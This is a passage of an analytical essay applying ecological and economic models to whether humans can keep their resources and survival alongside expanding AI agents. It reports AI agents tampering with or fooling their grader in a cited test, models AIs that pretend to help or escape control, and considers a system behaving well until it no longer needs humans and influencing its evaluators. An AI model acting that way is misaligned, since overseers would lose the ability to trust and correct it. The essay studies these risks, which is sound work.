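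The comparison with chimpanzees shows that indifference alone can cause an absolute loss. It is weaker as a prediction about people, who start out able to own a forest, outbid a logging company or take it to court, as chimpanzees never could. The comparison applies best to resources that nobody owns, or to a world where human ownership is no longer respected.

Rivals may still limit how much an AI takes even if it is strong enough to ignore the law. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers an AI that no government can punish and people who can flee to a rival AI. If the AI steals everything, the people leave for good, so it does better by "skimming", or taking less than it would cost them to leave. If moving would cost them 8 units a year, the AI could take 7 and they would stay. They would still suffer an absolute loss, but the cost of moving would limit it.

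This protection requires a rival that wants the people's cooperation. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) explains that AIs competing for human cooperation will offer more for it until humans receive its whole value. But that value falls to zero as AIs stop depending on humans, no matter how many AIs there are.

### Renting and owning

Suppose the two agents from the first example also need land. There are 100 units, and their combined yearly rent equals a tenth of all wealth. The bounded agent needs 10 units.

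| Year | Bounded agent's share of wealth | Yearly rent for 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 14% | 3.6 |
| 20 | 2.5% | 19.7 |
| 25 | 1.04% | 48.2 |
| 30 | 0.4% | 119.2 |

Shortly after year 25, a year's rent is more than the 50 units the agent owns. If the agent had no income, it would run out of savings in the sixteenth year.

The 10 units of land the agent needs always cost 1% of all wealth, since they are a tenth of the land and all the land together costs a tenth of all wealth. So the agent's share of wealth matters, because once it drops below 1%, the agent can't afford the rent even if it spends everything it has. Anything in fixed supply has a similar threshold if demand for it grows with total wealth.

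If the agent learned to live on half as much land, it could pay rent for only about four more years. Lower demand from the expansionist would help more. If total rent came to 1% of wealth instead of 10%, the agent would not reach its threshold until about year 38.

If the agent owns its 10 units, it pays no rent and loses nothing as long as someone enforces its title. By year 20, it could rent the land out for nearly 20 units a year. But taxes can take away part of this protection. Suppose the government charges owners a fifth of the market rent. The tax on the agent's land starts at 0.2 units a year and passes 50 after about 34 years. The agent could always pay it by renting out 2 of its 10 units, so it would lose the use of a fifth of its land instead of all of it.

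Owners may also sell their land, and those who spend the money then have to rent in a market that keeps getting more expensive. A satisfied agent has little use for the money, so it may be better than many people at holding on to its land.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest another way people could lose access to what they need, even in a rich economy. Businesses might stop making resource-intensive goods for people, or stop maintaining the supply chains behind them, because serving AIs is more profitable. This outcome is less certain than the effect on rents. If people still spend as much as before and the materials cost no more, someone can still profit by serving them. The danger is greater when the materials get more expensive, or when too few customers are left to support a large factory or network. An agent that owns its land but buys its food or spare parts is still exposed to this risk.

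### Korinek's model of people and machines

Landowners in the rent example could stay well off while tenants went under. The economist Anton Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, examines what happens when the populations can also grow or shrink. He treats people and machines alike, as entities that do work, use up resources, and multiply when they get more than they need for upkeep. In the simplest version, both do the same kind of work:

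output = T^α × (A_h × L_h + A_m × L_m)^(1−α)

T is a resource in fixed supply, such as land. L_h and L_m are the numbers of people and machines, and A_h and A_m are how much work each person and each machine does. The exponent α is the share of income that goes to the owners of the land, and the rest goes to whoever does the work.

Suppose α is one half, T is 1, and each person and each machine does one unit of work. Output is then the square root of the total number of people and machines. A person needs 0.1 units of output to live, and a machine needs 0.025 units to keep running. The table shows the numbers at which both populations hold steady.

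| Who owns the land | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| People, with no machines around | 100 | 0 |
| People own all of it | 133 | 267 |
| People and machines own half each | 93 | 872 |
| People own a tenth | 22 | 1,443 |
| Machines own all of it | 0 | 1,600 |

In this example, land ownership determines whether people's relative loss becomes an absolute one. If people own all the land, the arrival of machines reduces them to a third of the combined population, but their number grows by a third. Their wages fall by half and cover only a quarter of what they need to live, and rent from the land covers the rest. If the same machines own the land, they drive people to extinction.

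In Korinek's model, people who own everything benefit from machines only if a machine's output per unit of upkeep, multiplied by 1 − α, is higher than a person's. In this example, that means a machine has to produce more than twice as much per unit of upkeep as a person, and it produces four times as much.

The model also assumes that people multiply until each has just enough to live on, so the table shows population rather than living standards. If people owned all the land and kept their number at 100, each would have 25% more than they needed. The assumption is pessimistic for countries where people have few children even though they could afford more.

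Korinek then asks what happens if machines keep improving. In his result, human wages and numbers go to zero unless at least one of these conditions holds:

1. People keep everything, because machines have no property rights.
2. Machines have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into human goods.
3. Machines can't do without human labour for something they need.

Low niche overlap would satisfy the second condition, at least for the resources in fixed supply. The third condition may not last, because human help can matter less as AI instances multiply, as it does in the model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026).

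The first condition is stricter than the example requires. If people keep half the land while each machine comes to do four times as much work for the same upkeep, the land's yield rises enough to support about 315 people. Partial ownership can therefore be enough, as long as people keep their part.

In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) noted that machines could accumulate resources within the market by being more productive or more patient than people, or outside it by using superior intelligence or force. To protect people in the long run, he suggested that governments could regularly pay everyone enough to live on, give people restricted property rights that amount to a "human reservation", or steer technological progress.

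A payment protects people only if it rises with the price of what they need. In the rent example, a fixed payment of 5 units a year covers the rent for about 12 years, while a permanent right to use 10 units of land meets the same need indefinitely. A reservation is therefore more secure, but if its owners can't sell their land, they can't use the proceeds to move somewhere better.

### What economists expect for human income

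Recent work on advanced AI agrees more about humans' share of income than about how much humans will earn. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that the share of income paid for human work will probably approach zero, but takes no position on whether wages will rise in absolute terms.

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) argues that wages as a whole would not fall even if computers could do every kind of work. Computing power would still be scarce, so a worker would be worth the computing power needed to replace them. He cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second, and that computing capacity might eventually reach 10^54. On those figures, all human brains alive today would supply roughly one part in 10^26 of the total. Human workers could earn more than they do now and still receive almost none of the world's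 income.

Restrepo expects total wages to hold up because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. If they earned less than that outside the zone, the economy could increase its output by moving some of them in. An efficient market leaves no such gains, so wages outside must be at least as high as before.

This argument depends on human skill and computing power being the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if production needs other finite resources, because the zone would then have to compete with the AI economy for them. He still expects people to be better off, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and partly because people own those resources and would collect the higher rents. That is true of people as a group if they keep what they own, but it doesn't help a tenant who has to pay those rents.

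Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* is more pessimistic about wages. Its rough guess is a 1 in 3 chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what a person needs to live, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. It argues that AI can multiply workers and investment can multiply machines and buildings, but neither can multiply land. If land accounts for a tenth of production, and labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while land stays the same, wages fall by half unless better technology roughly doubles productivity.

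Better technology has more than made up for scarce land since the Industrial Revolution, and Epoch AI accepts that it might keep doing so for many years. But it can't do so forever, because even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason to doubt that wages can rise forever, but it is weak evidence about the next 20 years.

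Hunger used to set a minimum for wages, because when workers who couldn't afford food died, the survivors became more valuable. AI workers would remove that minimum, since they could do the same work and might need far less to keep running. Even someone who is worse at everything can gain by specialising and trading, and some people hope this principle, called comparative advantage, will protect human workers. Epoch AI replies that people could gain from such trade and still earn too little to buy food.

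Restrepo and Epoch AI disagree mainly about how severely land and energy will limit growth. They disagree less about welfare than about wages. Epoch AI notes that people could still live well if wages collapsed, and in the Korinek example they do, by living on rent.

Totals for humanity can also hide large differences between people. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to cause ever-increasing inequality, with most wealth going to the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors. Humans as a group might then own nearly everything, even though most individuals owned almost nothing. A tenant who could no longer afford the rent would be in much the same position whether the expansionist was an AI or a family trust.

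Taxes on the growing part of the economy could pay for transfers to such people, but governments may have to change what they tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe a first stage in which human work matters less but people are still the main consumers, followed by a second in which autonomous AI systems also absorb a growing share of resources. A sales tax on household goods would work in the first stage, but it would raise little from an AI that spends its income on more chips.

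### Heat and pollution

Owning land doesn't protect an agent from what its neighbours release. Suppose every 1,000 units of the expansionist's wealth produce enough heat and pollution to make 2 of the bounded agent's 10 units of land unusable. The bounded agent will have lost the use of nearly 4 units after 20 years and all 10 after about 25, though it still owns all of it.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* compares pollution to stealing, because a polluter makes a resource less valuable to its users without compensating them. A landowner therefore also needs a right to stop the pollution or be compensated for it. Compensation based on the land's original price would soon be too small to buy a replacement. If the whole region were overheating, there might be no suitable land left to buy at any price.

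It can also be hard to decide who is liable for a loss. A thousand agents might each release a harmless amount of heat into a river and together make it too warm to use for cooling. No single agent would have caused the loss, and each could truthfully claim that stopping alone would make almost no difference.

### Keeping the protection of the law

Both renters and owners depend on someone to enforce their rights. One optimistic argument is that AIs would want human property rights to survive. A participant in an online discussion distinguishes an AI that shares human values from one that cooperates with people because both sides gain. For example, an AI that only wanted paperclips could earn wages and spend them on paperclips. People could live on their investments and government benefits, much as pensioners do.

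In this view, AIs would have practical reasons not to take what people own. Large-scale theft would weaken the laws that the AIs rely on for their own plans. Each generation of AIs would also become obsolete, so it would not want to set a precedent for robbing the obsolete. An attempted takeover could fail and get the AIs punished, and fighting usually wastes resources that both sides could have kept.

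These reasons seem strongest when there are many AIs of similar strength and people still hold some power. They depend on AIs seeing an attack on human property as a threat to all property. But legal systems have often protected some owners while dispossessing others. If AIs can clearly distinguish human owners from AI owners, they can take human land without putting their own at risk.

Kulveit and colleagues are more worried that influence will depend on economic weight. Governments have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to provide schools and political rights. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the work and policing, governments would lose that reason. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or other rents and can be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is a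 partial counterexample, since its democracy was well established before it found oil and has lasted. Protections may therefore last longer if they are in place before governments stop needing their citizens.

Sharing out AI profits through the state could prevent poverty but make people more dependent on it. A government that paid for everyone's food and housing would have power over them, and they would have little to withhold from it. An inalienable right to land would leave them less exposed to that power than a monthly payment would, though they would still need a court to uphold the right.

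Even wealthy owners can lose political power as their share shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a strong position. Similarly, the bounded agent in the rent example might own its land outright and still have no say in setting the next property tax.

### What to measure

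An assessor should first compare how much electricity, land, water or computing time the bounded agents can actually use with how much they could use in an earlier year. The size of any common stock they draw on matters as much as their use of it, since the lake in the example was emptying for seven years before anyone went short.

For resources in fixed supply, the useful figure is the price of what a bounded agent needs as a percentage of its income or wealth. In year 20 of the rent example, a tenant and an owner each hold a 2.5% share, but the tenant's rent is 39% of its wealth, while the owner pays no rent. Prices can be misleading when the problem is pollution, because spoiled land may get cheaper. Measurements of heat, water quality and usable area would reveal that loss sooner.

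Ownership records should show who holds each essential resource, for how long, and whether they can sell it or borrow against it. Averages can mislead, because a few rich owners can make a whole population look secure. Legal title should count for less if nobody enforces it. An assessor could check how often weaker owners win in court against stronger ones, how long the cases take, and whether the losers comply.

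Shares are still useful as an early warning. Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking the AI share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with how much AI systems spend without supervision and what part they play in law-making and security. These figures can show a declining power to prevent an absolute loss, though not whether anyone has suffered one. To estimate how low a tenant's share can safely fall, an assessor can also multiply the fraction of all wealth spent on a fixed resource by the fraction of that resource the tenant needs.

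## Asking whether the expansionists need humans, and for how long

Two populations can also persist together because one needs the other. An expansionist AI that relies on people to repair its hardware would do worse without them. If people benefit too, the relationship is called mutualism. It might protect people even where property rights do not, but only until the AI can get the same help elsewhere with fewer resources.

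Clover and other legumes have this kind of relationship with soil bacteria called rhizobia. The plant feeds the bacteria, which turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. Some bacteria cheat by taking the food without supplying nitrogen. According to *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, the plant can't prevent this by admitting only the right bacteria, because microbes can deceive it and good partners can mutate into cheats. Cheats are also likely to appear because bacteria divide within hours, while a plant takes months or years to reproduce. The plant therefore has to judge what each partner supplies and cut off those that supply nothing.

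Mutualism can decay when one side has a substitute for the other. *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown* examines soils after 33 years of nitrogen fertilizer. Clover's preferred bacteria had become rarer and less beneficial to the plant, and each change accounted for about half of the benefit that clover lost. Other evidence is mixed. *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* cites a field study in which crop management had little effect on the bacteria, though crop management changes more than nitrogen levels. In the fertilizer example, the slow-breeding clover had the substitute, whereas the worry with AI is that the fast-multiplying agents will find a substitute for humans.

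### Lo and Zhao's model

Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT model this problem in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a draft of 18 November 2026. Their AI population consists of instances, each a fixed amount of computing power. Instances with the same policy, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year.

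In each generation, an instance either spends a fraction *c* of its resources on serving humans or puts everything into making more instances. Lo and Zhao call the first behaviour aligned, but "helpful" is plainer. A lineage's policy sets *f*, the share of its instances that help. A helpful lineage isn't bounded, because it too grows whenever it can.

Instances in a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can hit all of them. This happens with probability *p* in each generation. Humans then restore each helpful instance with probability *s* and each unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*. Targeting is perfect when *s* is 1 and random when *s* is one half. The table shows the average number of instances that each helpful or unhelpful instance leaves in the next generation, where *h*_H is what human repair adds for an instance that receives it, *h*_A is what the lineage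 can restore by itself, and *m* is normal growth.

| | After a shared failure | In a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful instance | s × h_H + h_A | m × (1 − c) |
| Unhelpful instance | (1 − s) × h_H + h_A | m |

Growth compounds, so the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth wins in the long run. In an invented example, failures have a probability of 0.02, helping reduces growth by 0.05, targeting is perfect and lineages can't repair themselves. Four lineages start at the same size and go through 100 generations, with two failures.

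| Share of instances that help | Final size (largest = 100) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 40% | 100 |
| 100% | 30 |

The lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first failure, when nobody restores it. The lineage that always helps gives up 5% of its growth in 98 generations for protection in the other two. A moderate amount of helping works best.

Being useful to humans in general does not provide this insurance. If a lineage keeps people healthy and those people then repair machines at random, its unhelpful rivals benefit just as much without spending any resources on people's health, so selection favours not helping at all. Similarly, maintaining power lines for expansionists would protect a bounded agent only if it could withhold repairs from those that harmed it.

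### How much help selection favours

The share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

where *r* = 2*s* − 1. If the result is below 0, the share is 0, and if it is above 1, the share is 1. Lo and Zhao call the three terms hedge, leakage and substitution. The hedge is the value of insurance, which rises with the chance of failure and falls with the cost of helping. Leakage is the repair that reaches unhelpful instances by mistake. Substitution is the repair that a lineage can do for itself.

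With the same invented probability and cost, the results are:

| Targeting accuracy | Self-repair as a share of human repair | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Helpful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 90% | 0% | 40% | 12.3% | 0% | 28% |
| 90% | 20% | 40% | 12.3% | 24.5% | 3% |
| 90% | 23% | 40% | 12.3% | 28.2% | 0% |

At 90% accuracy, helping therefore disappears long before AIs can repair themselves as well as humans can. More accurate targeting would delay this, but even with perfect targeting, helping disappears once self-repair reaches about 41% of the human level. With no self-repair, helping still disappears if accuracy falls below about 78%.

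The formula also assumes that each instance decides independently whether to help. If all the instances in a lineage act together, the lineage can't insure some instances and not others, so selection favours either full helping or none. At 90% accuracy, the 28% in the table would fall to zero. Selection would favour helping only if accuracy exceeded about 92.5%, and then every instance would help.

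Humans could instead reward helpful instances in normal generations. If the reward is worth at least *c*/*r* of an instance's normal output, instances benefit from helping even when nothing fails, and selection favours lineages that always help, however well they can repair themselves. At 90% accuracy, the reward must be at least 6.25% of normal output.

The cost of these rewards grows with the AI population. If every instance helped and nine in ten received the reward, humans would pay out the equivalent of about 5.6% of all AI output. If AI output were ten times human output, that would be more than half of what humans produced. They could probably afford this only by collecting rent or taxes from the AIs.

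### How the dependence can end

A lineage can put output into its own repair capacity instead of helping humans. At 90% accuracy and a cost of 0.05, each unit of output that a lineage gives up by helping brings it 16 times *h*_H in extra human repair. Once a unit put into self-repair yields more than that, selection abruptly eliminates helping. If it yielded 20 times *h*_H, lineages would put about 1.5% of their output into self-repair and none into helping humans. They gave up about 1.4% before the switch, so the total share used for protection would hardly change.

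Growth can end the dependence without better technology. Suppose self-repair is 2% as effective as human repair, which gives a helpful share of about 25%. If the AI population grows tenfold and people can do no more repairs than before, each instance gets a tenth as much human repair. Self-repair is then 20% as effective as human repair, and the helpful share falls to 3%. This applies to repairs that use technicians' time or spare parts, but not to a software patch that fixes every instance at once.

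This loss is permanent only if the AI population can keep growing with little human help, which is a surprisingly low requirement. Suppose a lineage grows by 10% in a normal generation. There are on average 49 normal generations for each failure, enough for the lineage to grow about 107-fold, so it can lose 99% of its instances in every failure and still grow in the long run. Such a lineage would look dependent on humans after a failure, but humans could not stop its growth just by refusing to repair it.

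Humans may also stop targeting their help. Judging AI behaviour takes effort, and people who don't make it may benefit from helpful AIs as much as those who do. In Lo and Zhao's version, people inherit whether they judge, and those who judge leave fewer descendants. In the invented example, if people who judge are 90% accurate and everyone else chooses at random, at least 69% of people must judge to sustain any helping. Real societies need not follow this path, because they could share the effort by paying evaluators from taxes.

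While humans control which AIs can run, they can also penalize unhelpful ones directly. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping reduces growth by 10%, pretending to help by 15%, and escaping control by 20%, and evaluators are wrong a tenth of the time. Honest helping wins only if the penalty reduces growth by between about 12% and 56%. A stronger penalty favours pretence, because evaluators sometimes penalize honest instances by mistake. As an example of a similar problem in practice, Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

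Good behaviour established under control may fade once control ends, possibly so slowly that decades of it would be weak evidence that it will last. If people restore instances at random after control ends, and helping puts an instance at a 5% disadvantage each AI generation, the ratio of always-helpful to never-helpful instances falls to about 8% of its former level in 50 AI generations, or roughly one human generation. The decline is much slower with targeted restoration. In three simulated cases, the average helpful share was still at least 87% in the first human generation and typically took 12 to 45 human generations to approach its long-run level, which was only 20% in one case.

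### Whether that much help is enough

The helpful share that is best for AI growth may be too low for human survival. Lo and Zhao use this equation for human population growth:

human growth = γ + Λ × [f × β₊ − (1 − f) × β₋]

Here γ is growth without AI, β₊ is the benefit from helpful activity, and β₋ is the harm from unhelpful activity. Λ is exposure, meaning how strongly AI affects people, and it rises with the number of AI instances per person.

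Suppose, with invented numbers, that β₊ and β₋ are both 1 and γ is 0.10 per human generation. If the helpful share is 40%, the term in brackets is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

| Exposure | Human growth rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.10 |
| 2 | −0.30 |

A rate of −0.30 shrinks the population by about 26% in a generation. So humans still decline once exposure passes 0.5 if only 40% of AI activity is helpful, the most that repair alone could sustain in the earlier example. If exposure can rise without limit, at least half of AI activity has to be helpful to prevent a decline.

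The result depends heavily on the coefficients. If helpful activity did twice as much good as unhelpful activity did harm, the bracket would be 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and humans would grow at any exposure. With equal coefficients, they would also keep growing if exposure levelled off at 0.4.

Lo and Zhao assume that unhelpful AI activity harms people and that its effect rises with the number of instances per person. They do not derive either claim from competition for land, rising prices or pollution. By definition, an unhelpful instance only puts its resources into copying itself. If it did that in orbit with its own materials, β₋ might be close to zero, and a million instances per person might do no damage. Because the harm is an assumption of the model, the model can't be used to show whether a growing AI share causes people an absolute loss.

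Under that assumption, the human population falls to zero if AI can outgrow humans without their help and the helpful share stays below the required level. If the share is above that level, both populations grow forever, since the model has no limit on land or energy. Reaching the required level can take much more accurate targeting than getting any help. With benefits twice as large as harms, no limit on exposure and almost no self-repair, humans need to target with about 94% accuracy to reach it, compared with 78% to get any help.

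An AI population with no self-repair can't drive humans to zero in this model. As the human population shrinks, people do less repair, so failures destroy more of the AI population and its influence shrinks. This gives humans some protection, but their numbers might still fall very low. In one simulation, AI grew and humans declined, then the AI population collapsed and humans recovered, and then AI began growing again. A real population could die out by chance at one of the low points.

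When AI can repair itself, the timing of early failures can decide the outcome. More people can do more repairs, which encourages AIs to help, and their help lets the human population grow. The same feedback can work in reverse. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, with failures at random times. In 52% of them, the helpful share reached the required level within ten human generations. AI had five failures in the first human generation of one successful run, but only one in that of an unsuccessful run. Early failures slowed AI growth and gave people more time.

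### What the model leaves out

Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They acknowledge that which AIs are built and run depends on companies' decisions as well as natural selection, and that human institutions are more complex than two inherited habits. When they model the two populations changing together, they generally assume that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to whatever selection favours, although in their simulations the adjustment can take many human generations.

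The AIs in the model do not plan, either. A more capable system might foresee that humans restore helpful instances, and so behave well until it no longer needs humans. It might also influence the people who evaluate it. In the model, pretending and escaping are inherited types, and no agent changes its strategy when its situation changes.

Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 random combinations of parameters, with no self-repair and no rewards. The helpful share was high enough for humans in only 2.4% of them. Adding a reward of 20% raised this to 36.4%. Making failures more frequent, targeting more accurate, helping less burdensome and the required share lower together raised the original 2.4% to 99.7%. They warn that these percentages are not probabilities, because they chose the parameter ranges for illustration. The exercise still suggests that occasional repair is a much weaker incentive than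 regular rewards.

### Chakraborty's model of governed mutualism

In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) starts with a relationship that already benefits both humans and AIs, and asks when it is stable. Humans supply things such as data, energy and maintenance, and AIs supply prediction and physical work, among other things. Each side gains more when the other offers what it needs. The outcome also depends on conflict and on governance, which includes laws, monitoring and the ability to undo decisions.

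The main mathematical result is that the system is stable whenever the forces that restrain it are stronger than the mutual benefits that amplify it. It then settles into the same state wherever it starts. Stronger governance makes this condition easier to meet, but the system may still settle into a bad state.

In simulations, moderate governance gave a score of 0.991 on a coexistence index. Without governance, the score fell to 0.320 and AI dominated. With too much governance, AI did not dominate, but the score was only 0.352 because useful AI development had also stopped.

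Chakraborty then varied the starting levels of AI development and governance across a grid of 1,225 points. The system reached coexistence from 52.5% of them, AI domination from 40.5%, and a state with little benefit to either side from 7.0%. A high initial level of AI development usually led to AI domination. These percentages depend on which starting points are on the grid, so they are not the odds of human survival. The stability result does not apply to the simulated system, because it would require every starting point to lead to the same state.

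Chakraborty says the simulations test a stylized model and don't measure real societies. The model also leaves out competition between AIs that help and rivals that don't, the main source of trouble in Lo and Zhao's model. A relationship could therefore pass Chakraborty's test and still decay as unhelpful AIs multiplied faster than helpful ones. Excessive control does harm in both models, but for different reasons. In Lo and Zhao's, heavy penalties favour AIs that escape or pretend to help, while in Chakraborty's, too much restriction stops AI development that would have benefited both sides.

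### What evidence could set the numbers

Self-repair is probably the most useful measure, because it shows how long expansionist agents might depend on humans. An assessor could shut down a service in a controlled drill and count how many of its instances AI agents restore without human help. The drill should include replacing broken hardware, paying suppliers and restoring power, because restarting a program in a data centre that people keep running would not count as full self-repair. Repeating the drill every year would show how quickly self-repair was catching up with human repair.

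Estimating the probability of failure would require a record of events that stopped every instance of a model at once and from which instances recovered only if someone restored them. Lo and Zhao know of no such record. Using ordinary outages would overestimate the probability, since most services return within hours and keep their customers. It is easier to estimate how much helping slows growth, by comparing similar AI services with and without a commitment to public work.

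Targeting accuracy depends on whether people can identify helpful AIs and whether they then support them. Suppose evaluators classify 95% of instances correctly, and institutions support 90% of those classified as helpful and 10% of the rest. Overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%. A trial could test this by giving evaluators a mixture of AIs whose behaviour the organizers know, including some that pretend to help.

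The effects on humans are the hardest to measure. A researcher could compare regions with different amounts of AI per person, but AI companies may choose regions that are already rich. Population growth is also a poor measure of harm, since people often have fewer children as they become richer. The measures of absolute loss described earlier, such as the price of essentials relative to income, would work better, but a researcher would still have to check whether unhelpful AI activity caused any loss.

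## Checking the ecological assumptions against agents that can be copied and rewritten

Ecologists developed the tests in the previous sections for organisms that keep their traits while their numbers change. Developers can rewrite an AI agent between one count and the next, and a capable agent may learn to rewrite itself. Part of the theory still holds. A megawatt-hour that powers one machine can't also power another, and a type that can't replace its losses still disappears. But several other assumptions fail, and some of these failures can change a finding of coexistence to one of exclusion.

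### Fixed traits and unavoidable trade-offs

In the invented one-resource example, the bounded type survived because it could hold steady with 1.0 unit of the resource left unused, while the expansionists needed 2.5. If the expansionists copied enough of the bounded type's frugal design to cut their half-saturation level from 10 to 2, and kept their maximum growth rate of 1.0, their R* would fall to 0.2 × 2 / (1.0 − 0.2) = 0.5. At that level, the bounded type would grow at only 0.4 × 0.5/1.5 = 0.13 a month and lose 0.2, so it would die out, and its cap would no longer prevent this. A bounded population of 30 would shrink to 1 in a little over four years.

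This is strategy-stealing applied to a design. The copy doesn't have to be good, because any half-saturation level below 4 gives the expansionists an R* below 1.0, which is enough to exclude the bounded type.

The bounded type's developers could copy the improved design in return. If both types had a maximum growth rate of 1.0 and a half-saturation level of 2, they would tie, and 30 bounded units could persist beside 69.5 units of expansionists. But the bounded type would not fully recover from an accident. If half its instances failed, both types would grow into the gap at the same rate, and the bounded type would reach only about 18 units before the resource ran short again. If the expansionists had the accident while the bounded type was at its cap, they would recover completely, because the bounded type could not grow into the gap.

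Species can change their minimum needs too, but more slowly and less reliably. Bernhardt, Kratina and colleagues (2020), in *The evolution of competitive ability for essential resources*, kept populations of a single-celled green alga in seven environments for about 285 generations. Some populations were short of nitrogen, phosphorus or light, and others were exposed to salt. All five populations that were short of phosphorus evolved a lower R* for it, by 43% to 85%. Of the five short of nitrogen, two improved, two did not change and one got worse by 47%. None of the five short of light improved measurably, and two got worse.

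Bernhardt and colleagues then used Tilman's theory to predict which pairs of populations could coexist on nitrogen and phosphorus. The theory predicted stable coexistence for one of the ten ancestral pairs and for 28% of the 698 pairs they considered after selection. Predicted exclusion was about as common as before (52%, up from 50%), but there was a smaller share of unstable pairs, in which whichever population got ahead would win. Ten ancestral pairs are too few for a firm comparison, and the researchers never grew the populations together, so the experiment doesn't show whether more pairs would actually coexist.

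The invented example also relies on a trade-off in which the frugal type grows slowly and the fast type needs more to survive. Bernhardt and colleagues found this trade-off among their algae, though it explained only 11% to 30% of the variation in maximum growth. They found no sign that populations needing less of one resource needed more of another.

Agents face trade-offs as well, since a smaller model usually costs less to run but can do less. However, a better chip or training method can make an agent both faster and more efficient, and a rival can adopt it without going through 285 generations of scarcity.

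A rewrite can also reverse the result of the invasion test. In the three-resource example, a rare bounded type grew at 2.18 because the expansionists used human custom at a rate of only 1. If the expansionists rewrote themselves to use it at a rate of 6 and changed nothing else, the rare bounded type's growth rate would fall to −0.27. An assessor should therefore repeat the test with designs that the rival could plausibly adopt.

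### Growth that slows as numbers rise

The invasion test can mislead where there is an Allee effect, in which a population shrinks when small and grows when large. The effect is named after the ecologist W. C. Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

AI agents could show the same pattern if they work better in large groups. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population of *N* agents that makes one joint attempt to add members in each period. The attempt succeeds with probability *p*(*N*). A success adds an average of κ new members for each existing one, and the population loses a fraction μ of its members whether or not the attempt succeeds. The expected change in each period is

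*N* × [κ × *p*(*N*) − μ]

so the population grows only if *p*(*N*) is greater than μ/κ. If the agents worked separately, each one's chance of success would not depend on *N*. A type that shrank with ten members would then also shrink with ten thousand.

For agents that work together, Crawley and Tanaka assume that failure becomes less likely as the group grows:

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀) × (*N*/*N*₀)^(−β)

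Here *p*₀ is the success rate at a size *N*₀ that someone has tested, and β measures how much collaboration helps. Setting *p*(*N*) equal to μ/κ gives the size at which additions just match losses:

critical size = *N*₀ × [(1 − *p*₀) / (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In the worked case, a laboratory tests 16 agents that succeed 10% of the time, and they would need to succeed 20% of the time for their population to grow. With β at 0.035, doubling the population reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4%, but a population larger than about 463 would still grow. The table shows how much this threshold changes when one input changes.

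| Case | Critical size |
|---|---|
| Original | 463 |
| Collaboration helps twice as much (β = 0.07) | 86 |
| Collaboration helps half as much (β = 0.0175) | about 13,400 |
| Tested success rate is 12% instead of 10% | 244 |
| Required success rate is 25% instead of 20% | about 2,900 |

A tester who released 16 of these agents would see them die out and might conclude that the type can't invade, even though a population of 1,000 would grow. Starting the test with few individuals makes sense in biology because a new species usually arrives in small numbers, but an operator with enough computing power can start a thousand instances in an afternoon.

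Bounded agents can have a critical population size too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they share a maintenance team that costs 100 units a month, and each instance earns 2 units a month more than it costs to run. They need at least 50 instances to pay for the team. A population of 60 might persist beside expansionists for years, but an accident that left 40 could end it, so the coexistence would not be stable.

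In this deliberately simple model, the loss rate is constant and resources never run short, so a population above the critical size grows forever. If operators noticed large populations more easily and shut them down faster, the loss rate would rise with population size and might cancel the benefit of collaboration. The threshold also depends on each success adding members in proportion to the number already there. If each success added a fixed number instead, growth per member would fall as the population grew, at least with the values in the worked case.

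Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that any current population is near a threshold. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on security tasks, which are closer to the task in the model, cover groups of at most 16 agents. They recommend increasing populations gradually in controlled conditions and measuring success at each size. Testing a claim of coexistence this way means running the invasion test from several starting sizes.

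### Variation and selection without foresight

In the standard account of evolution, mutations arise whether or not they are useful, and nobody chooses which individuals survive. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will also shape AI agents. He thinks AI systems will meet three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents.

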